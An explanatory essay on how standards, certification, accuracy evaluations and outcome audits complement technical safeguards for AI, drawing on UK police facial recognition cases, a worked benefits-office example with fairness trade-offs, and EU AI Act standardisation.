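# Standards, certification and outcome audits as complements to technical safeguards for AI systems

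## Technical safeguards and the institutions that check them

Engineers can make an AI system less harmful by changing the data it learns from, the model itself, the score at which it raises an alert, or the software around it. Standards bodies, certifiers, test laboratories and auditors write down what a system or its operator must achieve, check whether it does, and find out what happened to the people affected. Their work is long established in fields such as electrical safety and medicine but fairly new in AI.

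A recent arrest in England shows why technical safeguards and the institutions that check them depend on each other. On 8 January 2026 (the date given in Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*), police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, on suspicion of a burglary 100 miles from his home. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, reported that face recognition software had matched him to CCTV footage of the burglar. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for nearly ten hours. His photograph was in the police database only because officers had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

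The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had bought the software from the German company Cognitec and later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, to test it. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. But at certain settings it produced false matches for 5.5% of Black faces and 4.0% of Asian faces, against 0.04% of white ones. Police chiefs had known of the bias for about sixteen months when officers came to Choudhury's door.

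It is unclear whether bias caused this match, since anyone can have a lookalike. Thames Valley Police deny that the arrest was unlawful and attribute it to officers' own visual comparison of the two faces. But one of their officers had conceded to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Choudhury is claiming damages.

### The basic terms

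Choudhury's night in custody is an *algorithmic harm*, meaning damage to a person that results from the output or use of an automated system. The harm here came from use as well as output, because the software only returned a photograph and officers made the arrest.

A *technical safeguard* is a change to an AI system or its surrounding software that is meant to prevent or limit harm. In face recognition, the obvious example is the match threshold. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, disregards scores below the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer matches with innocent lookalikes (false positives) but misses more of the people police are looking for (false negatives). British police must also have a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every match before anyone acts on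 it. This safeguard consists of training and guidance rather than software, and it did not prevent Choudhury's detention.

A *standard* is a published document with requirements or methods that others can follow and be checked against. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795 covers how to test a biometric system and report the results. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) followed it when testing NEC's face recognition software for police in London and South Wales, and the National Physical Laboratory (2026) followed it again for another company's product. A test that meets ISO/IEC 19795 has measured the system's errors properly, however many it finds. A *performance standard* goes further and sets a required result, such as a maximum error rate. A *process standard* sets what an organisation must do, such as assess risks and keep records.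 *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes requirements, which contain "shall", from guidelines, which mostly contain "should", and says that guidelines alone do not amount to a compliance regime.

*Conformity assessment* is any check that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. The *assessor* is the person or organisation that carries out a certification, evaluation or audit. *Certification* is one possible outcome of conformity assessment. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (Hadfield, Arai and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products meet specified requirements. The attestation has a scope and an expiry date. A certificate for the police software might cover version 5.5, at one threshold,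 on images above a certain quality, for two years. If a force lowers the threshold, the certificate no longer covers its use of the software. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that the certification body or laboratory is itself competent and impartial. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service grants it.

The last two terms are easily confused. An *accuracy evaluation* measures how often a system's outputs are right, and in which ways they are wrong, on cases whose true answer is known. Mansfield knew the true answers because the laboratory had recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for film extras, and photographed them. An *outcome audit* examines how a system in use affected people. The British government asked for something close to one after the NPL's findings. According to a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the government told the police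 inspectorate to look at whether the bias had affected people, as part of a wider inspection.

The inspectors published their report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, says that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead and not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied on it so heavily that they took inappropriate action. No laboratory test of the software would have revealed these problems. Mansfield had expressly left officers' judgement of the matches out of scope.

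A *combined scheme* joins technical safeguards to at least one of standards, certification or outcome audit. British policing may soon have one. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government announced plans to legislate for police face recognition and to set up an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

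### Who does the checking, and what they check

In a *first-party* check, an organisation assesses its own product or work, as Cognitec would if it tested its own algorithm. In a *second-party* check, the customer does the assessment, as the Home Office did in 2022. Its tests of the newly upgraded software found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men. In a *third-party* check, the assessor is a body with no stake in the sale or the use, such as the NPL. Even then, the sponsor can matter. The NPL delivered its final report on the Cognitec software in April 2025, but the public did not see it until December.

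The same organisation can have different roles. London's Metropolitan Police is a customer when it buys face recognition software, but it is the first party when it reports on its own use of live cameras to scan crowds. Its figures are useful, but they are self-reported. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* says the force counted ten people whom the cameras had falsely flagged in the year to September 2025. None was arrested. Eight were Black, an imbalance the force called statistically insignificant on so small a sample.

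An assessor can check an organisation (whether a police force trains its operators and keeps records), a product (how often a given version errs at a given setting) or a result (whom police stopped, and whether they were the right people). ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, applies to the first kind of check. A London court case shows that passing one of these checks implies little about the others.

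In February 2024 live face recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition and lost. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court reviewed a policy that the force had adopted seven months after stopping him, and held that it put clear enough limits on where, why and against whom officers may use the cameras. The judges stressed that the merits of the technology were not their concern.

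The court upheld the organisation's rules but made no finding about results. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, academics who study AI in policing, ask who will now check that officers follow the policy on the street. They also point out that police routinely delete each watchlist after the operation, so no outsider can later work out how officers compiled it or whom the cameras missed.

### Why engineering alone is not enough

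One argument is that deciding how much error is acceptable is a social choice. British police made that choice twice within about a month. After the NPL reported the bias in police facial recognition in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to raise the match threshold. This technical safeguard reduced the bias significantly. But Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites internal documents in which the share of searches that produced a potential match dropped from 56% to 14%. At the usual 25,000 or so searches a month, the number with a potential match would fall from 14,000 to roughly 3,500. Forces complained, and the council reversed the order the following month.

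Those percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were useful. Even if they did, an engineer could not work out how many wrongful suspicions are acceptable for each solved burglary, particularly when the suspicions fall mostly on some groups. Different mathematical definitions of equal treatment can also conflict. Standards bodies are badly placed to answer as well. NTIA observes that they hesitate to settle disputes about values and often publish ways to measure a risk without setting an acceptable level. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a compliant product is acceptably safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) gives the example of whether a dataset is "representative", which could be a mathematical, legal or moral question. Hadfield and colleagues conclude that governments have to set the objectives because only they have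 the legitimacy to do so.

Better engineering can make the trade-off less severe. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. If that holds up in operation, police will no longer have to choose between getting more leads and reducing bias, as they did in 2024. They will still have to pick a threshold, and the system will still wrongly flag some innocent people.

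Another argument for certification is that it can show buyers quality they cannot judge for themselves. The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970, in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using second-hand cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth £10,000 and half, the lemons, are worth £4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer about £7,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the cars left on the market are mostly lemons, and buyers lower their offers again. Good products disappear even though people would have paid for them. AI has the same problem wherever buyers cannot see quality, because a company that spends heavily on safety has trouble charging for it. A credible certificate would let buyers see the difference, but Hadfield and colleagues point out that certifiers will not invest in building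 such schemes until they see demand for them.

The police case fits this account only in part, because the buyer did find out about the bias. Home Office ministers knew of it in October 2024. Those who did not know were outside the sale, including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that the office had heard only the week before. Choudhury was not a customer either, so he could not have chosen a better supplier. Certificates help buyers choose, but someone in his position depends on test results being public or on a regulator with a right to see them.

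Test conditions can also differ from those in actual use. In Mansfield's study of the NEC software, all of the roughly 4,000 searches with still photographs ranked the correct person first among more than 178,000 images. The photographs were portraits, selfies and snapshots of volunteers, which the laboratory had cropped to show a single face. The inspectors who looked at real searches in 2026 found users uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

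A perfect score of this kind also covers only people who are in the database. The searches had no threshold, so the software would return its nearest candidates even if the right person was missing. If a burglar has never had a mugshot taken, the top candidate is an innocent person, but this error does not lower the 100% score. The 99% figure for the Cognitec software has the same limitation.

Tests can also overstate error rates. With live cameras, a watchlist of 10,000 faces and a threshold of 0.6, Mansfield estimated one false alert for every 6,000 passers-by who were not on the list. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts among more than three million scanned faces, also at a threshold of 0.6, according to POST. That is about one in 300,000, a fiftieth of the laboratory's estimate. The estimate was shaky because it rested on false matches for only seven volunteers, and the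 force may count alerts differently. Whatever the explanation, the test was a poor guide to how many people would be wrongly flagged in London.

### Where the combined approach came from

The early literature on combining technical and institutional measures is now mostly of historical interest. Its main works predate ChatGPT, the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, but later schemes still draw on their ideas.

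*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, responds to lawyers who wanted public bodies to disclose their source code. It argues that disclosure is neither necessary nor sufficient, since reading code often fails to reveal how a program will behave, and there are good reasons to keep some rules secret. It proposes that an agency first publish a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule, which, like a sealed envelope, hides the rule and prevents the agency from changing it later. With each decision, the agency would issue a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the rule, that the committed rule produced that result. An outsider could then confirm that the same rule applied to everyone. Applied to the police database, this could prove that officers ran every search at the same threshold, but an overseer would still have to judge whether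 that threshold was right.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues shifted attention from single decisions to AI developers' promises, and asked how outsiders could verify those promises. Their proposals included third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and shared records of incidents, alongside technical measures such as audit trails and secure hardware. Audits of the companies that build the most capable models are partly based on these proposals.

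*AI Certification* (2021), by Peter Cihon and colleagues, applies the hidden-quality argument to AI and presents certification as a remedy. It also draws on management research to describe two ways certification can fail. An organisation can earn the certificate without changing its practices, or it can faithfully meet every requirement while the harm continues because the requirements were wrong.

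## Deciding which instrument deals with which part of a harm

An organisation that first works out how a harm would come about is less likely to pay for a certificate that misses the problem. As a starting point, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) divides a system's life into stages, from deciding whether AI is worth using, through data, modelling and testing, to deployment and monitoring. For each stage it lists who is responsible, and it grades the team's process separately from its results. Trials on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance found faults in both, but nobody has yet followed such a system for long enough to know whether fixing the faults reduces harm.

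The same stages are useful for tracing a single harm from cause to effect.

### A benefits office, link by link

Suppose a benefits office buys a model that scores each claim for the risk of overpayment. (Amsterdam built a model for a similar purpose.) Staff investigate the claims with the highest scores and suspend payment during the investigation. One claimant is a cleaner whose hours change every week and who reports all her earnings correctly. The model flags her claim, the office stops her money for three months, and she falls behind on her rent.

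Several failures combined to cause the harm. The model learned from past investigations, mostly of people with irregular earnings. It predicted whether an investigator would record an overpayment, even if the office had caused it. Managers set the threshold at a score that would keep investigators busy. A caseworker saw "high risk" on the screen and treated it as evidence. The cleaner appealed, but her savings ran out before the office replied.

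| Link | What goes wrong | What the office or its engineers can change | Which instrument decides or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Past cases over-represent people with irregular earnings | Investigate a random sample of claims and train on those | A process standard requires records of where data came from; a certifier inspects them |
| Target variable | The office's own mistakes count as the claimant's | Relabel the cases so that only misreporting counts | A standard defines the target; an accuracy evaluation uses freshly investigated claims |
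| Threshold | The model flags too many correct claims, or more in one group | Move the threshold | A performance standard sets maximum error rates; an accuracy evaluation measures them |
| Staff use | Caseworkers treat a score as proof | Block suspension until someone records evidence | Certification covers training and procedures; an outcome audit reads real case files |
| Appeal | The reply comes too late | Keep paying until the appeal ends | A process standard sets a deadline; an outcome audit counts delays and reversals |
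| Effect on claimants | Debt, lost housing, abandoned claims | Repay and compensate | An outcome audit traces flagged people, including those who never appealed |

The office doesn't need everything in the table. If it had kept paying the cleaner during the appeal, she would have kept up with her rent even though every earlier link had failed. But with that policy, some people would keep money they were not owed, and the office would have to decide whether it can accept that.

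Half of the links lie outside the model, where checks are rarest. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which 57% of responsible-AI measures examined the model and only 3% examined the full system. The paper's own search through 4,259 documents found 58 on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together, and nearly two-thirds of those proposed or discussed a method without applying an existing one. The paper contrasts this with aerospace, where auditors have to test for a fault at the level where it arises. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, involved both control software that had been changed without adequate review and pilots who had not been trained to handle its errors. Testing either alone could have missed the danger. Similarly, in the benefits office, an accurate model and a conscientious caseworker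 can still produce a wrongful suspension if the screen shows a label without reasons.

### Why engineers cannot choose the fairness criterion

Like the police chiefs with their match threshold, the benefits office has to decide how much error it will accept. It also has to decide what counts as treating two groups equally. Suppose groups A and B each have 3,000 claimants, and the office has overpaid 30% of group A and 20% of group B. In both groups, the model misses 30% of the overpayments and 60% of the claims it flags are overpayments, so it seems to treat the groups equally.

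Group A has 900 overpaid claimants and 2,100 correctly paid ones. The model flags 1,050 people in this group, of whom 630 (60%) were overpaid and 420 were correctly paid, so it wrongly flags 20% of the correctly paid claimants. In group B, the model flags 420 of the 600 overpaid claimants and 280 of the 2,400 correctly paid ones, or 11.7%. A correctly paid claimant in group A is therefore 1.7 times as likely to have payments stopped as one in group B.

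Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that the office has overpaid. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that are real overpayments. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of overpayments that the model misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of correctly paid claimants the model flags. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p is not, FPR has to differ unless the predictions are perfect, though better predictions make the difference smaller.

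Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, which American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the Florida data they were arguing over, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a tool that passed Northpointe's test was bound to fail ProPublica's.

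Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Such scores cannot be equally reliable in both groups and also have the same average in each group for people with the same true outcome, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof also applies to human judges, so the office would face the same trade-off if it scrapped the model and relied on people. Kleinberg and his colleagues deliberately do not recommend one kind of fairness over the other.

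The office's options are all unattractive. It could bring group A's false positive rate down to 11.7% and keep its flags equally reliable, but it would then miss about 59% of that group's overpayments, up from 30%. Or it could equalise the error rates by wrongly flagging 200 more people in group B, but this would not help anyone in group A. An engineer can work out these consequences, but the office has to choose between the options, within whatever the law allows on treating groups differently.

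Some researchers think the conflict matters less in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, point out that few practitioners insist on exact equality. When they allowed small differences between groups, they found many models that came close to equality on FPR, FNR and PPV together, both in their analysis and in experiments on five real datasets. Suppose the benefits office raises the threshold a little for group A, so that PPV is 63% and FNR is 33%, and lowers it for group B, so that PPV is 58% and FNR is 28%. The false positive rates are then 16.9% and 13.0%, and no measure differs by more than five percentage points. The office would still have to establish whether its data permit such a model and whether the law permits separate thresholds.

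This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the theorem that fairness is hopeless. But someone still has to say why a gap of five points is acceptable and ten is not. They also have to choose whether to measure the gap as a difference or a ratio, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes. If false positive rates are 20% and 12% in one region and 2% and 1% in another, the difference is larger in the first region but the ratio is larger in the second. An auditor who looks at only one of these measures may miss a case that the other would have caught.

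Another proposal, in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), is to require different kinds of fairness from different outputs. The scores would be equally reliable in both groups, and the yes-or-no flags would have equal error rates. This is mathematically possible, but the flags, which are what stop payments, would still be right more often in one group than in the other.

Specialists may also choose different fairness measures than the people affected would. In *I think this is fair* (2025), none of the 26 participants who focused on outcomes picked demographic parity, which requires the system to select the same share of each group. AI experts often use that measure because it is easy to apply and common in legal compliance. Twenty-six people are too few to represent the public, but the result is a reason to ask the people affected before writing a fairness measure into a standard.

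Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, suggest a sensible division of labour for decisions that vary by place. Before anyone looks at the outcomes, the regulator declares who counts as comparable, with help from experts and affected people, and how much regional variation a fair system may show. The auditor then does the calculations. The regulator sets these criteria first because anyone who set them afterwards could pick ones that give the verdict they want.

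In a further test on simulated cities, audits that used a numerical threshold borrowed from elsewhere flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems as unfair. Recalculating the threshold for each population reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.2%, close to the intended 5%. However, the recalibrated audit caught only 22.4% of unfair systems, so passing it would be weak evidence of fairness.

### Complements and substitutes

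Once each link has an instrument, the office needs to know whether the instruments help one another. Two instruments are *complements* if having one makes the other more valuable. They are *substitutes* if having one makes the other less valuable. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, state the test as an inequality. For two instruments that an office either has or lacks, and with V for the value they produce, it comes to this:

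V(both) − V(second only) ≥ V(first only) − V(neither)

Suppose a log of every decision prevents no wrongful suspensions by itself, since nobody reads it. An outcome audit prevents 10 a year without the log, because the auditors can't reconstruct most cases, and 40 with it. The two are complements because the log prevents none alone but 30 a year when added to the audit. The relation is symmetric, since the audit also prevents 30 more a year with the log than without it.

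Milgrom and Roberts explained why foreign companies that copied single Japanese management practices were often disappointed. When practices support one another, adopting only some of them can leave a company worse off than adopting none. An office that pays for the log but postpones the audit makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

The case for treating audits and engineering as complements rests mainly on incentives. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a vendor that must meet a visible minimum, such as a documentation requirement, to sell its product, but pays a penalty only if harm occurs and someone can prove it. The vendor therefore meets the minimum exactly and spends on real harm reduction only as far as the expected penalty justifies. Burnat and Davidson call this *proxy compliance*.

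In the paper's worked example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing. It is 0.37 when the customer cannot easily switch supplier and there is no independent audit. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 0.27, and adding independent audit rights lowers it to zero. The zero follows from the assumed strength of the audit, which in the paper's equations would eliminate the harm even if the customer were locked in. The direction of the effect is more informative. An audit complements the vendor's engineering because it raises the chance of a penalty, so the vendor gets more out of each pound it spends on safety. But it substitutes for the customer's own monitoring, which falls to zero in the same example because there is no harm left to look for.

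Economists have similarly debated safety rules, which apply before an accident, and liability, which applies afterwards. Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* finds that using both is generally better because each is inadequate alone. Regulators lack information, while some injured people never sue and some companies could not pay damages. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar conclusion for cases where money cannot fully compensate the victim, such as death or serious injury.

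*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) shows that a safety standard can correct the failings of negligence law under uncertainty, and that a standard used alongside liability should be less strict than one used alone. This matters for certification because a standard with the right strictness for use alongside liability will be too weak if it replaces liability.

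Some American bills would make that replacement, at least in part. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes some state measures that require companies to follow voluntary AI standards and others that reward them with legal protection for doing so. California's SB 813, according to the law firm Pillsbury, would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless they caused the harm through intentional misconduct. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill had stalled and that its supporters planned a new version with a different form of protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced, would require less of developers, protecting them from liability for a critical harm if they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol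 and a transparency report.

A reasonable argument for such shields is that few companies will volunteer for demanding certification without getting something in return. Whether the trade is good depends on how much the certificate demands. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a shield would reduce the vendor's expected penalty, and the vendor would cut its safety spending unless the certificate required it. A certificate that only requires the vendor to publish a document demands very little. Certificates in other markets have sometimes misled the people who relied on them. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines software for interpreting DNA evidence, argues that a badly designed auditing standard can lend credibility to audits that satisfy its wording but miss its purpose.

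A requirement can also displace effort without any shield. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that makes a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. In their simplest version, illustrated here with invented numbers, each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, because safer products sell better, and pays the square of the safety it adds. With no requirement, each adds 0.5, so the product reaches 1.0 and each company makes 1.0 minus 0.25, or 0.75.

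Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.8. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.8 whatever the developer does. If the developer adds nothing, it makes 0.8 at no cost, which is more than 0.75. It therefore stops working on safety, and the rule lowers the product's safety from 1.0 to 0.8.

The regulator can avoid this by putting requirements on both companies. If the developer must reach 0.6 and the finished product must reach 1.2, safety rises to 1.2 and each company makes 0.84, more than it made without any rules. Each company would have been willing to do more without the rules if it could have relied on the other to do its part.

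A weak rule backfires by displacing safety work that the developer was doing voluntarily. Where the buyer is not the person who gets hurt, as with the benefits office, a vendor may have done little of this work, so a weak rule has less to displace. The office should still be wary of a scheme that certifies only the office's procedures and places no requirements on the company that built the model.

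### When a second layer adds protection

A common argument for combined schemes is that one layer will catch what another misses, and sometimes it does. Suppose 1,000 errors would each lead to a wrongful suspension. A technical control, such as a rule that blocks suspension when the payroll data are incomplete, stops 90% of them, leaving 100. An audit then catches half of those in time for the office to correct them, which leaves 50, or 5% of the original errors.

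If the control misses 10% of errors and the audit misses 50% of those, both miss 5% of all errors (0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05). The 50% has to be measured among the errors the control missed. The audit's overall miss rate is a safe substitute only if the two sets of misses are independent, meaning that errors the control misses are no harder for the audit to find than any others.

Suppose instead that the engineers tuned the control on a test set with no claimants who hold two part-time jobs, and that all the errors it misses involve such claimants. If the auditors use the same test set, they catch none of the 100 errors. The share of errors remaining is then 0.10 × 1.00, or 10%, the same as with no audit. Most real arrangements probably fall between these two cases. An audit that found one in five of the control's misses would leave 8%.

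Shared blind spots often come from the labels, and hiring a different auditor does not remove them. Chouldechova warns that the COMPAS data recorded a person as reoffending only if the authorities found out. American police at the time were clearing 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably had. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, a fairness test on those records can mislead even when the auditor does it carefully. The benefits office has the same problem if it counts every uninvestigated claim as correct. Investigating some claims at random, regardless of their scores, would give the auditors evidence that did not depend on the model or on investigators' old habits.

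Even the independent layers in this example are substitutes by Milgrom and Roberts's test. The audit alone would have caught 500 of the 1,000 errors, but once the control is in place it catches only 50. That may still be well worth paying for, particularly if each error makes someone lose their home, but the office should budget for an audit that prevents 50 wrongful suspensions, not 500. The audit is worth more if the engineers act on what it finds. Once they know that people with two jobs account for the remaining errors, they can change the control so that fewer errors reach the auditors next year.

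## Choosing or writing the standard

Four of the six links in the benefits office's chain depend on a standard, whether for data records, the target variable, error rates or appeal deadlines. The office can adopt a published standard or write its own requirements into the vendor's contract. By July 2026 the main international committee on AI had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. But a published standard contains what its committee could agree on, which may not include what matters most to claimants.

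### How a standard is made

EN 18286 took nearly three and a half years to become the first standard with legal effect under the EU's AI Act. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act.

In May 2023, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on high-risk AI. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021, and one of its working groups drafted the text.

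According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the draft then went to public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, when participating countries could vote and comment. Seventeen partner organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, could also comment, as could anyone else through a national standards body. The formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC published the standard that summer. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced on 19 October that it had listed EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal, which gives a standard legal effect.

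National standards bodies appoint the experts who draft the standards, but the bodies themselves cast the formal votes. The European Commission described the rest of the committee in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials follow the work and explain the law, but they don't draft or vote. The EU also funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. One of them, Small Business Standards, chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286.

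A text that so many parties have to accept can easily become too general. About a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

### Process standards and performance standards

An assessor can check compliance with a process standard from documents and interviews. They ask for the risk assessment, see who signed it and compare it with what staff say they do. One process standard can also cover thousands of products, including some that did not exist when the committee wrote it. EN 18286, for example, applies to providers of high-risk AI in every sector.

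The drawback is that an organisation can do everything on the list badly. A vendor can pay a consultant to fill in a risk assessment the week before the assessor arrives, and the assessor will find it complete. In a worse case, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The certifier's job was to assess procedures and paperwork, and it did not test the implants.

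A performance standard requires someone to test the system. It leaves engineers free to reach the required result however they like, but it also gives them a reason to concentrate on the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory because their software detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the limit. An AI vendor can get a misleadingly good result without fraud, by choosing easy test cases or by reducing the error that the standard measures while letting another get worse. For example, if a standard measures only how often a model for screening claims flags honest claimants, a model that flags nobody would pass, even though it would miss every dishonest claim.

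Performance standards work best when people agree on what counts as an error, errors show up quickly, and the test resembles real use. Wrongful flags in the benefits office meet these conditions fairly well, as long as the office investigates some claims at random. A process standard is usually better for harms that are rare, slow to appear, or different from one use to the next. An acceptance test can't detect that a claimant will lose her home two years after a suspension, but the office can require a record of every suspension and make a named person responsible for following it up.

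Most arrangements need both a standard that sets a pass mark and one that makes someone responsible for retesting, because a pass this year doesn't show whether next year's version of the model would also pass.

Some standards, like ISO/IEC 19795 for biometrics, set a test method but no pass mark. Judging by its title, JTC 21's draft on "evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems" looks like another.

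In the United States, many organisations start from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and mostly about process. It divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities, *map* covers the system's context and whom it could affect, *measure* covers testing and tracking the risks, and *manage* covers deciding which risks to deal with and how. Under *measure*, the benefits office would choose a way of counting wrongful flags and write down why it chose it. The framework is a good guide to what a contract should cover, but it deliberately sets no level of acceptable risk, so a vendor that promises to "follow NIST" has promised very little.

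### Making "appropriate accuracy" testable

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". If the benefits office copied those words into its contract, it would have trouble rejecting any model. Suppose the office has overpaid a quarter of its claimants. A vendor could report that its model classifies 75% of them correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would have the same accuracy.

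A testable version might read:

> At the score threshold the office uses to open investigations, the model shall flag fewer than 10% of correctly paid claimants with irregular earnings and fewer than 10% of those with steady earnings. The vendor shall show this at 95% confidence, using claims from the past six months that the office picked at random and investigated regardless of score. The office shall repeat the test every year, and before it uses a new version of the model or a new threshold.

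The clause requires the false positive rate to be measured separately for people with steady earnings and for people like the cleaner, because a combined rate could be low even if the rate for the second group were high. Ministers or the office's managers should set the 10% limit, not the vendor's engineers.

The confidence level limits the chance that a model passes by luck. Suppose the sample contains 600 correctly paid claimants with irregular earnings and the model flags 55 of them. That is 9.2%, which is under the limit, but a model with a true rate of 10% would flag 55 or fewer about 27% of the time. At 95% confidence, the model passes only if it flags 47 or fewer (7.8%), because a model with a true rate of 10% would flag that few less than 5% of the time.

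Sample size also matters. With 60 claimants instead of 600, the model could flag at most one and still pass. A good model, with a true flag rate of 5%, would then fail about four times in five, whereas with 600 claimants it would almost always pass. If a quarter of claims in each group are overpaid, the office has to investigate about 800 claims per group to find 600 correct ones, or 1,600 across both groups. This is expensive, so a small office may have to settle for a test that rejects some good models.

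The contract needs a second clause that limits missed overpayments, or the vendor could pass the test by flagging hardly anyone. It should also say what happens after a failed test, or the office may have to keep paying for a model it has proved is bad.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Since 1985, the EU has written product laws that set only "essential requirements", such as appropriate accuracy, and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. A *harmonised standard* is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the Commission has listed it in the Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities treat the company as complying with the requirements the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show by other means that it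 complies.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. EN 18286 covers the Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system, so a company that follows it gains no presumption that its AI system is accurate or unbiased, or that people can oversee it properly.

Before listing a standard, Commission officials compare it with the law and with a checklist. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. The first AI standard to pass this assessment nevertheless covers a company's procedures, because the Act itself requires a quality management system. The Commission had already considered the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and judged it unsuitable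 for this purpose, partly because it uses a different concept of risk.

If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### The delay and the new dates

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

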